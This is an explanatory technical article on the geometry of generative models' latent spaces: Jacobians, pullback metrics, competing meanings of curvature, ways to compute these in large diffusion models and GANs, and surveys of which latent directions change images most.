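# The geometry of latent spaces in generative models, and what it reveals about their behaviour

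## Generators, latent spaces and manifolds

A generative model is a program that produces new images, texts or sounds resembling its training data. Many such models use a neural network, called the generator, to turn a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an output. The latent space is the set of all codes that the generator accepts. Nearby codes usually give similar outputs, but steps of the same length can change the output by different amounts. One small step may turn a face to the side, while another changes nothing visible. Researchers describe this unevenness with differential geometry, the mathematics of curved surfaces. They hope to learn what a model can vary, where it copies its training data and where its outputs are likely to fail. The measurements can require a lot of computation, so it matters whether they reveal anything that a simpler check would miss.

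### How the models produce an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator trained against each other. *Geometry of Deep Generative Models for Disentangled Representations* (Shukla, Uppal and colleagues, 2018) describes the training as a min-max game in which the discriminator learns to tell real samples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator gets wrong. After training, the user needs only the generator, which turns a code z, drawn from a simple distribution (typically a Gaussian), into an image G(z) in one pass. The latent space is the space of these codes. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so it cannot directly map a photograph back to a code.

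A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps each image to a narrow Gaussian distribution over codes, and a decoder, which maps codes back to images. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian, so that codes drawn from the standard Gaussian after training decode to plausible images. The latent space is the space of codes, and the decoder is the generator G.

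Diffusion models produce an image gradually. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes the standard version. In training, a fixed process mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε, giving x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, where ᾱ_t falls towards zero as the step number t grows. A network learns to predict the noise. Generation starts from pure noise x_T and removes a little at each step. The choice of latent space is less obvious here. *Lightening Anything in Medical Images* (2024) treats the starting noise as the latent variable, which has as many numbers as the image itself. But the standard sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise alone does not determine the image. Deterministic samplers add no fresh noise, so their steps together form a single function G from starting noise to image.

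A latent diffusion model runs the same process on a compressed image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), an encoder shrinks the image's height and width by a factor f, diffusion takes place on the smaller grid, and a decoder restores full size. With f = 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. This saves computation, as *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. Either the starting noise or the finished grid passed to the decoder could be called the model's latent space, and the two can have different geometry. *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?* (Humayun, Amara and colleagues, 2024) mostly measures the decoder of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model of this type, so its figures describe the last stage of generation and not the denoising network, which determines what the picture will contain.

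StyleGAN, a GAN from NVIDIA, also has more than one latent space. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) first draw a code z from an input space Z. An eight-layer mapping network f turns z into a second code w in an intermediate space W; both spaces have 512 dimensions. A synthesis network then builds the image from a starting block that is the same for every image. The code w enters at each layer as a "style", which sets the scale and offset of that layer's feature maps. Separate noise inputs supply random detail such as the placement of individual hairs, so w alone determines the image only if the noise stays fixed.

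The second space, W, was added because codes in Z follow a fixed distribution, which has to reproduce the proportions of the training data. If a set of portraits contains no long-haired men, for example, the map from Z to images has to bend around the missing combination, since every region of Z will eventually be sampled. Karras and colleagues argue that f can undo much of this bending because it determines the distribution of codes in W, which isn't fixed in advance. Their argument explains the design, but how straight W actually is has to be measured.

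### A sheet of paper in a room

A bent sheet of paper hanging in a room illustrates most of the geometry needed here. Every point on the paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers read off a grid printed on the paper are enough to locate it. The paper is an example of a manifold, a set that looks like flat space of some dimension up close, however it bends in the larger space around it. The printed grid corresponds to the latent space, and the room corresponds to the space of all possible images, which has one axis for every pixel value. The generator G maps each grid position to a point in the room.

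If a stiff card touches the paper at one point and has the same slope there, the card, extended in all directions, is the tangent space at that point. It contains the directions in which one can start moving along the paper. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) formally define the tangent space as the set of velocities of smooth curves through the point.

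The Jacobian J connects the grid to the card. It is the matrix of first derivatives of G, with one row per output number and one column per latent number, and a small latent step Δz moves the output by approximately JΔz. If the paper forms part of a cylinder of radius R, then

G(a, b) = (R cos(a/R), R sin(a/R), b),

and the two columns of J are (−sin(a/R), cos(a/R), 0) and (0, 0, 1). They span the tangent space. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular, because paper bends without stretching.

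The generator's Jacobian, J, describes how the generator stretches latent space near a point. If the latent space is two-dimensional, J maps a tiny circle to an ellipse in the tangent space. The half-axes of the ellipse, divided by the radius of the circle, are the singular values of J. They are 1 and 1 for a sheet of paper bent without stretching, and 3 and 1 for a rubber sheet pulled to three times its length in one direction. A singular value of zero means that the sheet has collapsed in one direction, so a step in that latent direction has no first-order effect on the output. The singular value decomposition of J also gives the latent directions that the generator stretches most and the output directions in which the change appears. The pullback metric, JᵀJ, measures latent steps by the change they cause in the output.

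These objects are much larger in a real generator. A 1024 × 1024 colour image has 3,145,728 values, so the Jacobian of StyleGAN with respect to w has about 1.6 billion entries at each latent code.

A surface can be bent and still have zero curvature in the geometer's sense. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) gives the example of a rolled-up sheet of paper, which has zero curvature because a straight line drawn on it is still the shortest route along the surface.

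### The data manifold and the learned manifold

The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data of practical interest lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. One example is dSprites, a synthetic dataset of 64 × 64 greyscale images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, which Koulakis and Seibold (2026) use in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*. Each image is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but images of the same shape vary only in size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The images therefore form three separate four-dimensional manifolds, one for each shape.

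For photographs nobody has such a list of factors, and the case for the hypothesis is indirect. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the arguments. Random pixels almost never form a natural image, but a natural image usually remains one when slightly deformed. Learning an arbitrary distribution in so many dimensions should require an impossible amount of data, yet generative models succeed. Studies that estimate the dimension of image datasets all find values orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. This is good evidence for some low-dimensional structure, but weaker evidence for one smooth surface of constant dimension. Kiani and colleagues expect the dimension of real data to vary from region to region, and *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and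 colleagues, 2024) defines a manifold so that its dimension can vary. The number of independent directions at a point is its local intrinsic dimension.

Ross and colleagues also distinguish the data manifold, which is the surface that real data occupy, from the learned manifold, which is the set of outputs that the model can produce. Anything computed from a generator and its Jacobian describes the learned manifold, and applies to the data manifold only to the extent that the model fits the data well. However, Humayun and colleagues call the set of generator outputs the "data manifold", and Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, note that this usage is common.

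The two surfaces can differ even when a model appears to fit perfectly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can reconstruct every real image without error while its encoder fills only part of the latent space. The decoder never received the remaining codes in training and may map them to images far from any real one. A measurement at such a code would correctly describe the decoder but give no information about the data.

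A close fit to the data does not prove that a generator's manifold has the same dimension as the data manifold. A one-dimensional thread, folded back and forth densely enough, passes close to every point of a two-dimensional sheet. *Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses a construction of this type to show that a manifold of lower dimension can approximate the data manifold as closely as desired. But *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk, 2020) proves that if a generator of fixed size has too few dimensions, its best achievable error on the training samples keeps growing as samples are added. In a test on flat five-dimensional data, with 100 to 1,000 samples and latent spaces of one to seven dimensions, the error rose with the number of samples when the latent space had fewer than five dimensions, and was zero when it had five or more.

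### When the outputs form a smooth manifold

To apply differential geometry to the set of outputs G(Z), Shao and colleagues require G to be smooth and its Jacobian to have full rank at every code. With d latent dimensions, this means all d singular values are above zero, so no latent direction collapses. Checking every code is impossible, so they offer conditions on the network instead: a smooth, monotonic activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) and weight matrices of maximal rank. *Variational Autoencoders with Riemannian Brownian Motion Priors* (2020) adds that no layer may be narrower than the one before it. This is needed because a narrower layer loses directions even if its weight matrix has maximal rank.

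Even these conditions guarantee only an immersed manifold, which may cross itself like a figure of eight. At a crossing, two different codes give the same image and the surface has two tangent spaces. Shukla and colleagues write that each latent point maps uniquely to the manifold under the conditions of Shao and colleagues, but those conditions do not imply this. To exclude crossings, G must also be one-to-one and, strictly, its inverse must be continuous too.

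Real networks depart from this ideal in two main ways. Many use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a corner. Balestriero and colleagues work out the consequence. The latent space divides into many regions with flat sides, and within each region ω the generator is exactly linear apart from an offset:

G(z) = A_ω z + b_ω.

The learned manifold is made of flat facets joined at edges, like a cut gemstone. The Jacobian J equals a constant matrix A_ω on each facet, so the manifold bends only at the edges, where J does not exist. The edges occupy zero volume in the latent space (*Bounds all around*, 2021), so a random code almost never lands on one. First derivatives are therefore safe to use, but curvature formulas, which need second derivatives, return zero on every facet and miss the bending. Newer models often have smooth activations. Stable Diffusion,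 for example, uses GELU, and Humayun and colleagues treat the piecewise-linear description of that model as a first-order approximation.

The other difficulty is that a facet can have a lower dimension than the latent space, because a ReLU that outputs zero blocks whatever passed through it. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses the rule that a product of matrices never has higher rank than any of its factors, so later layers cannot restore the lost dimensions. In practice, the Jacobian's singular values are seldom exactly zero, but many are close to it. The Jacobian then has full rank even though many of its directions barely affect the image. Humayun and colleagues therefore replace the rank with a soft count, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to one. Singular values of 1, 1 and 0.01 give a rank of 3 but a soft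 count of about 2.06. Other researchers ignore singular values below a chosen threshold. With either method, the dimension of a learned manifold depends partly on a convention.

### Judging whether a measurement is useful

Many of the experiments use a geometric quantity as a detector, for example of images copied from the training set, and measure its performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. If two copied images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two original ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the copy scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a copy and an original, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

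AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are, so it can make a detector of rare events look better than it is. Suppose 10 images in 10,000 are copies, and a detector flags nine of them along with 5% of the originals. Its AUROC would be high, but about 500 of the 509 flagged images would be originals.

Three tests help to show whether the geometry was needed, which a high score also leaves open. First, the geometric quantity should predict something that does not follow from its definition. A large singular value means by definition that the output changes a lot in that direction, so finding large pixel changes there only confirms the arithmetic, while finding that human viewers reject the resulting images would be new information. Second, the quantity should outperform a simple baseline. If it takes thousands of network passes to compute and identifies visually complex images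 no better than the size of the compressed image file, there is little reason to compute it. Third, changing the quantity should change the model's behaviour in the expected way. A property of the Jacobian could correlate with copied images because image simplicity causes both. Steering generation away from that property, with the prompt and random seed held fixed, shows whether the copying stops.

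## The pullback metric and how it is computed

Since a small latent step Δz moves the output by approximately JΔz, the squared length of the movement is

‖G(z + Δz) − G(z)‖² ≈ (JΔz)ᵀ(JΔz) = ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz.

The matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it pulls the output space's measure of length back to the latent space. It has one row and one column per latent dimension, so for StyleGAN's w it is 512 × 512, however many pixels the image has. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) derive it this way in *Latent Space Oddity*. They define a Riemannian metric as a smooth function that assigns a symmetric positive definite matrix to every point. "Positive definite" means that every non-zero step has a positive length. JᵀJ meets this definition if G is smooth and no latent direction collapses. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (2018) traces the mathematics to Gauss's work on surfaces.

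Adding up small steps gives the length of a path. If γ(t) is a path through latent space, with t running from 0 to 1 and velocity γ̇(t), the corresponding path of outputs has length

L = ∫₀¹ √(γ̇ᵀ JᵀJ γ̇) dt,

with J taken at each point of the path. The metric also gives the factor by which the generator expands a small volume, √det(JᵀJ), which is the product of the singular values of J. Local scaling is the logarithm of this factor. For decoders that output an uncertainty as well as an image, Arvanitidis and colleagues add a second term to the metric.

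### A worked example

Take the generator G(a, b) = (a, b, a²), whose outputs form a long trough with a parabolic cross-section. The columns of its Jacobian are (1, 0, 2a) and (0, 1, 0), so

JᵀJ = diag(1 + 4a², 1).

At the bottom of the trough, where a = 0, this is the identity matrix, and small latent steps have the same length as the output movements they cause. At a = 1 it is diag(5, 1). A small step along a now moves the output √5 ≈ 2.24 times as far as the step itself, while a step along b still moves it by its own length. The straight latent path from a = 0 to a = 1 has length 1 in the latent space, but on the trough its length is

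∫₀¹ √(1 + 4a²) da ≈ 1.48.

A straight line through the room between the same two outputs would measure only 1.41, but it leaves the surface.

The volume factor at a = 1 is also 2.24, but it doesn't show that all the stretching happens along a. Frenzel, Teleaga and Ushio (2019), in *Latent Space Cartography*, redraw latent spaces as cartograms, maps in which each region's size is proportional to this factor. These maps treat the stretching as equal in all directions. Frenzel and colleagues acknowledge that it usually isn't, but they found the maps useful for comparing nearby codes.

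The trough's metric changes from place to place, but the trough is only a bent sheet of paper. If we replace the coordinate a with s, the distance along the parabola from the bottom, the metric becomes the identity everywhere and the sheet unrolls flat. The variation came entirely from the choice of coordinate. A surface is intrinsically curved only if no change of coordinates makes its metric constant, even within a small region. Arvanitidis and colleagues write that the latent space should be seen as curved because distances in it change with position, but that change alone does not imply intrinsic curvature.

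### What papers mean by "curvature"

Intrinsic curvature in this strict sense depends only on the metric and its derivatives, so it could in principle be measured without leaving the surface. Scalar curvature reduces it to one number per point, which is 2 on a sphere of radius 1 and 0 on the trough. But papers on generative models also use "curvature" for at least four other quantities.

Some papers measure how a surface bends in the output space. *Autoencoders for a manifold learning problem with a Jacobian rank constraint* (2023) uses the surface's deviation from its tangent plane. By this measure the trough is curved. Its bending along a, the reciprocal of the radius of the best-fitting circle, is 2 at the bottom and about 0.18 at a = 1. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) instead penalises the second derivative of the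 decoder along random latent directions and calls this directional curvature. On the trough, the second derivative along a has length 2 everywhere, even where the surface is nearly straight, because it also includes the change in speed along the surface as a increases.

Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, use "curvature" for the rate at which the leading latent direction rotates as the code moves. The leading direction is the one that changes the output most. They also call this rate local complexity, a name that Humayun and colleagues use for a different measure. The leading direction is the a axis on either side of the trough, so it never rotates, even though the surface bends. At the bottom, both singular values equal 1, so there is no leading direction. More generally, when the two largest singular values are close, the leading direction can rotate a lot while the metric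 hardly changes.

In work on diffusion models, "curvature" often describes a probability density. *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) studies the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density of noisy images, which is the Jacobian of the score function. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) explains that for a Gaussian, this matrix with its sign reversed is the inverse of the covariance matrix. If one axis is independent of the others and has a variance of 0.01, the curvature along it is 100. This curvature measures how tightly the probability is concentrated, and it can be high even when the space is flat.

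Curvature can also mean the curvature of the training loss. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) takes second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights, while *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) takes them with respect to the input image. Neither quantity describes the shape of the set of outputs, so a finding that memorised images have "high curvature" in one of these senses is not evidence that the learned manifold bends sharply near them.

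### How the output distance enters

JᵀJ measures changes in an image by differences in pixel values, which are a poor guide to what people see. Moving a striped shirt sideways by the width of one stripe changes many pixels greatly, while slightly blurring a face changes them little. Small output changes can instead be measured with any matrix M that varies smoothly with the output, which gives the metric JᵀMJ. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) observes that choosing a metric then means choosing a space whose distances one already trusts.

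For images, that space usually consists of the internal activations, or features, of a vision network φ. The metric is then the ordinary pullback through the combined map from code to image to features, which corresponds to M = J_φᵀJ_φ. LPIPS, a widely used distance of this kind, compares two images by their features in the early layers of a pretrained network and approximates human judgements of similarity. Wang and Ponce used it to compute metrics for several GANs in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*. To check how much the choice of distance mattered, they compared the LPIPS metric with metrics based on squared pixel error and on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that uses no neural network, at 100 random codes in each of three image GANs. The entries of the matrices correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, although their overall scales differed.

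The agreement did not extend to sound. For a GAN trained on piano recordings, Wang and Ponce compared distances between waveforms with distances between spectrograms, which show how much of each pitch is present over time. The correlation fell to 0.53. Under the waveform distance, 17 of the 100 latent directions accounted for 99% of the total squared stretching, but under the spectrogram distance only two did. The number of important directions therefore depends partly on the chosen distance.

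Zaher and colleagues argue that ordinary vision features are also unreliable for images. Standard classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images changed in ways that people barely notice but that alter the classifier's features and output. An optimiser searching for a short path under a metric built from such features can exploit this weakness. The path may end at an image that the classifier labels a dog but a person still sees as a cat, even though every image on the path comes from the generator. Zaher and colleagues therefore take the features from a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. They sum the pulled-back distances from several of its layers, dividing each by the layer's number of activations so that large layers do not dominate.

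They tested this on counterfactual explanations, which are images altered just enough to change a classifier's answer. On animal faces from StyleGAN2, their method changed the answer in 95% of cases, compared with 96% for a competing method that used pixel distance and 94% for one that used ordinary classifier features. Its images were much closer to the originals when distance was measured with the features of a separate robust network (0.31, against 1.85 for the pixel method and 1.75 for the classifier method). The gap was far smaller when distance was measured with the features of a separate ordinary network (0.53, against 0.70 and 0.65).

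Zaher and colleagues' results may not be due to the metric alone, because their method also starts from a path to a real image of the target class and optimises the whole path, whereas the competing methods take local steps from the original image. In a cleaner comparison, they interpolate between images under four metrics. Flat latent distance and pixel distance gave incoherent intermediate images, ordinary features gave better ones with some fading and sudden changes of class, and robust features gave the smoothest sequences. This supports the argument, but they judged the sequences by looking at examples. Wang and Ponce's high correlations do not contradict the argument, since they tested no robust features and measured the metric at single codes, whereas an optimiser can find the few directions in which two metrics disagree.

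When a decoder outputs a probability distribution, for example over the next word, the natural choice of M is the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how much a small change in the distribution's parameters alters the probabilities. *Pulling back information geometry* (2021) shows that pulling this metric back through the decoder gives the same metric as computing Fisher–Rao directly with the latent code as the distribution's parameter.

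### Computing the metric in large models

The direct way to find J is to change one latent number at a time and record how the output changes. This is practical only with a few latent dimensions. In FLUX.1-schnell, a fast text-to-image model, the code for a 512 × 512 image has 65,536 numbers. *JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass through the model's network takes 0.307 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so one pass per latent number would take more than five and a half hours for a single code. The function that *JIVE* differentiates maps a noisy code to a predicted final code of the same size, so J would have about 4.3 billion entries.

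Most methods therefore never write J down. They compute only its product with a chosen vector v, which a finite difference approximates with two passes:

Jv ≈ (G(z + εv) − G(z)) / ε.

Forward-mode automatic differentiation, which carries derivatives through the network alongside the activations, also computes the product Jv, but without a step size ε. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes products with Jᵀ, so applying it to Jv gives JᵀJv. On FLUX.1-schnell, Zhang and colleagues needed 0.617 seconds to compute Jv and 1.302 seconds to compute JᵀJv, which raised memory use from 22.3 to 35.4 gigabytes.

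Computing the length of a single step requires only Jv, because vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖². But measuring a path requires many such lengths, and optimising the path means recomputing them repeatedly. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) reports that automatic differentiation still required too much computation beyond toy networks, so it builds the full Jacobian from finite differences instead.

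**Finding the leading directions.** Repeatedly multiplying by JᵀJ, a procedure called power iteration, turns almost any starting vector towards the latent direction that the generator stretches most. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. On the trough at a = 1, the vector (1, 1) becomes (5, 1) and then (25, 1), so its angle to the a axis falls from 45° to 11° and then 2°. Convergence is slow when the largest singular values are close together. To save time, Zhang and colleagues also tried a single multiplication, which favours strongly stretched directions without isolating them.

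*Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) keeps only the leading input direction when it converts a desired change in a diffusion model's internal features into a change of the model's input. This works well if the desired change lies mostly along the feature direction that the leading input direction produces, but otherwise it loses most of the change.

**Lanczos iteration.** Wang and Ponce start from the distance between outputs instead of the Jacobian. For a fixed code z₀, half the squared distance between G(z₀) and G(z) is a function of z with its minimum at z₀, where its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is exactly the metric. Terms involving second derivatives of G drop out because they multiply the difference between the two outputs, which is zero at z₀. The product of the Hessian and a vector can be computed by backpropagating twice or from the difference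 between two gradients. Lanczos iteration combines a series of these products to estimate many leading directions at once, whereas power iteration keeps only the latest vector. Since it needs only these products, it also suits matrices too large to store, as *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) points out.

The time saved depends on the model. When Wang and Ponce requested half of all directions, the fastest version, which uses differences of gradients, cut computing time by 68% for a GAN with 4,096 latent dimensions, 33% for StyleGAN2 with 512, and only 3% for BigGAN with 256. Requesting fewer directions would save more time. The fastest version was also less accurate and took more iterations to converge.

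Lanczos iteration as used here does not compute the smallest singular values. Wang and Ponce consider this harmless for their purposes because those directions barely change the image. But the missing values matter for the volume factor, which is the product of all the singular values. A singular value of 0.001 lowers the natural logarithm of the volume factor by 6.9, while a singular value of 100 raises it by only 4.6. The missing values also affect estimates of local dimension, which depend on where the small values begin.

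**Random projection.** For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, Liang and colleagues choose a small set of random, mutually perpendicular latent directions, use finite differences to measure how the output changes along each, and compute the metric only within the subspace they span. The average squared stretching over these random directions is an unbiased estimate of the average over all directions. However, the leading direction within the subspace can be far from the true one, because with 100 random directions in a 65,536-dimensional space, the subspace contains on average only 0.15% of any given direction's squared length. A measured rotation of the leading direction therefore need not reflect a rotation of the true one.

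**Step size.** Larger steps generally make a finite difference less accurate. On the trough at a = 1, a one-sided step of 0.1 gives a slope of 2.1 in the third coordinate instead of 2. A central difference, which compares steps of 0.1 forwards and backwards, gives exactly 2 because the errors cancel. For general smooth functions, halving the step halves the error of a one-sided difference and quarters that of a central one. But if the step is too small, rounding errors swamp the change in the output, especially in the low-precision arithmetic that large models often use. Zhang and colleagues use a step of length 4, where a typical noise code has length 256. Their estimate is therefore the average change over a noticeable move, not strictly a derivative, though this may suit their aim of making images more varied.

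The choice of method can also depend on software. *FishBack* (2026) computes a pullback Fisher metric for language models with 8 billion parameters. It uses central differences, which need two forward passes per product. Forward-mode differentiation would need only one, but it conflicts with the optimised code for the models' attention and normalisation layers. The paper also restricts the calculation to the 1,000 top-ranked tokens from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so the metric leaves out changes in the probabilities of rare words.

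### Testing estimators on known surfaces

Estimators of volume and curvature must be tested on data whose true values are known, and for photographs they are not. Koulakis and Seibold built a benchmark that includes mathematical surfaces with exact formulas, such as spheres and a torus, and two sets of images that vary in a few controlled ways. For the first set, they regenerated dSprites with smoother edges and 16 values for each of its four factors, giving 196,608 images. For the second, they extended COIL-20, which contains photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, with changes of scale and rotations within the picture, giving 92,160 images.

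Because the images lie on a regular grid of known factor values, central differences between neighbours give the metric directly. Koulakis and Seibold use it to compute volume and scalar curvature. They also estimate reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. A circle's reach is its radius, and two parallel sheets have a reach of half the gap between them. Low reach can therefore mean either that the surface bends sharply or that two parts of it nearly touch despite being far apart along the surface.

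In theory, the errors in volume and curvature fall with the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing divides them by four. On a four-dimensional grid, that requires 16 times as many images. On surfaces of known curvature, the grid method was substantially more accurate than a general-purpose estimator published in 2021, even when Koulakis and Seibold gave that estimator its best setting at every point. The comparison is deliberately uneven, since only the grid method uses information about how the samples are arranged. The grid method is meant to provide reference values for testing methods that work without this information.

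No exact values exist for the image sets, so Koulakis and Seibold checked whether the estimates stabilised as the grid became finer. Volume was more stable than curvature and reach. Beyond a certain point, a finer grid can make the estimates worse. If the images stay at 64 × 64 pixels, neighbouring images begin to differ mainly in how edges fall across pixels, and curvature amplifies these artefacts because it requires repeated differentiation. Smoothing the metric before computing curvature reduces the artefacts but may also remove real variation.

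Koulakis and Seibold also tracked the image manifolds through the layers of a β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger penalty on its codes. Curvature rose and reach fell in the deeper layers, while the manifolds of different objects moved apart on the way to the latent code. These values are less reliable than those for the mathematical surfaces because the β-VAE uses ReLU activations, so its layers lack the smoothness that the error rates require.

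The method works for manifolds of up to four or five dimensions. An estimator that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to be reliable on a larger model, but passing it does not show that the shortcuts used on models with hundreds or thousands of latent dimensions are accurate. Random projection, for example, loses little when there are only four directions.

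## Which latent directions change the image

The eigenvectors of the pullback metric are latent directions, and their eigenvalues rank them by how much they change the image. Each eigenvalue λ is the square of a singular value of the Jacobian J, so a small step of length s along its eigenvector changes the image by about s√λ.

In 2021, Wang and Ponce surveyed these rankings in seven GANs: DCGAN, an early convolutional model; FC6GAN, which turns the activations of an image classifier back into pictures; BigGAN and BigBiGAN, trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects; PGGAN, a face generator; and StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. They computed the metric at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each model, using LPIPS as the image distance.

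### A few directions dominate

The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. They measure the squared change in the image, so a small step along the leading direction changes the image roughly 300 to 100,000 times as much as an equal step along the last one. Wang and Ponce call this unevenness anisotropy. In BigGAN, 10 of the 256 directions account for 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues. That count depends heavily on the cutoff, since reaching 99.9% takes 53 directions and 99.999% takes 224.

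They also asked whether the same directions change the image most at different codes, a property they call homogeneity. Angles between eigenvectors are an unreliable comparison when eigenvalues are close, so they took the eigenvectors from one code, measured how strongly the generator stretches them at a second code, and correlated the results with the second code's own eigenvalues. The few largest eigenvalues dominate this correlation on a linear scale, while a log scale gives every order of magnitude equal weight.

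| Latent space | Dimensions | Directions for 99% | Directions for 99.9% | Similarity, log scale | Similarity, linear scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC6GAN | 4,096 | 297 | 502 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 53 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| PGGAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 167 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| StyleGAN, faces, Z | 512 | 12 | 27 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| StyleGAN, faces, W | 512 | 124 | 355 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2, cats, Z | 512 | 8 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
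| StyleGAN2, cats, W | 512 | 23 | 57 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Across the four StyleGAN models in the survey, the log-scale similarity was 0.62 to 0.73 in Z and 0.87 to 0.90 in W. So a direction that barely changes one image usually has little effect on others, especially in W. The linear-scale similarity is lower in most models, so the strength of the leading directions varies more from code to code than you would expect from the log-scale figures.

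Karras and colleagues argue that StyleGAN's mapping network can undo much of the bending in Z. The image responds more evenly to directions in W than to directions in Z, and much of the unevenness in Z comes from the mapping network itself. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) found that the singular values of StyleGAN2's mapping network cluster sharply around zero, so most small changes to z barely change w. The evidence that W is also more uniform from place to place is weaker. Log-scale similarity rose from Z to W in all four models, but linear-scale similarity rose in two and fell in two.

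### Why random directions hide the differences

Someone who explores a latent space in random directions will see nothing like this range. If H is the metric and v a random direction, the squared rate of image change along v is

α(v) = vᵀHv / vᵀv = Σ cᵢλᵢ,

where cᵢ is the share of v's squared length that lies along eigenvector i. In n dimensions each share averages 1/n, so α averages out the eigenvalues. Its mean is the mean eigenvalue, and Wang and Ponce show that its variance is

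Var(α) = 2/(n + 2) · Var(λ).

If 10 of 256 eigenvalues equal 100 and the rest equal zero, the squared rate of change along an eigenvector is either 100 or zero. It averages 3.9 along random directions, with a standard deviation of only 1.7, so almost all of them appear to have a moderate effect.

This may explain why a penalty used in StyleGAN2's training does not even out the eigenvalues. The penalty increases with variation in the rate of change along random directions. Equal eigenvalues would minimise it, but averaging keeps it fairly small even when the eigenvalues are very unequal.

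It also affects which codes give realistic images. Codes drawn from an n-dimensional Gaussian nearly all have a length close to √n, and usually only a small part of that length lies along the leading directions. Wang and Ponce (2021) show in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Models and Its Applications*, the slides for their conference talk, that codes of the same length lying entirely within the leading directions usually give extreme, unrealistic images. Yet the Gaussian assigns these codes the same density as ordinary ones.

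### The effect of training

A generator's Jacobian is the product of its layers' Jacobians, so a direction becomes dominant if successive layers all amplify it. In BigGAN, the later layers strongly stretch the same directions that the first layers stretch most. To test whether training causes this, Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys what the network has learned. After shuffling, BigGAN's layers no longer amplified the same directions. In most of the shuffled models, the eigenvalues fell off more slowly and the largest one was smaller. Training therefore makes the latent space more uneven than the architecture and the sizes of the weights alone would.

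The control's results are less clear for homogeneity. The similarity between codes stayed strong in some shuffled models but fell almost to zero in others. Part of the problem is that the measure only works when the eigenvalues are unequal. If the metric were the identity matrix everywhere, the space would be perfectly homogeneous, but the correlation would be undefined.

### GANSpace and SeFa

Two methods for finding editing directions approximate the leading eigenvectors without computing the full metric. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduced SeFa, which uses only the generator's weights. The first step in most GANs is y = Az + b, so moving the code by a vector n shifts y by An, whatever the starting code. SeFa chooses the unit vectors n that maximise ‖An‖², which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. This matrix is the pullback metric of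 the first step alone. In StyleGAN, A consists of the weights that turn w into styles. The calculation takes less than a second, and its results match those of the full metric to the extent that later layers amplify the same directions.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For BigGAN, it passes random codes through the first layer, applies PCA to the activations, and uses linear regression to find the corresponding latent directions. If the layer is linear with Jacobian J and the codes follow a standard Gaussian, the covariance of the activations is JJᵀ. PCA then gives the output directions that J stretches most, and the regression recovers the matching latent directions, which are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ.

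The connection is looser for StyleGAN, where GANSpace applies PCA to the codes w themselves. *OptGAN* (2022) contrasts this with SeFa, which in effect analyses the weights. The principal components of w are the directions in which the codes vary most, but the image is not necessarily most sensitive to these directions.

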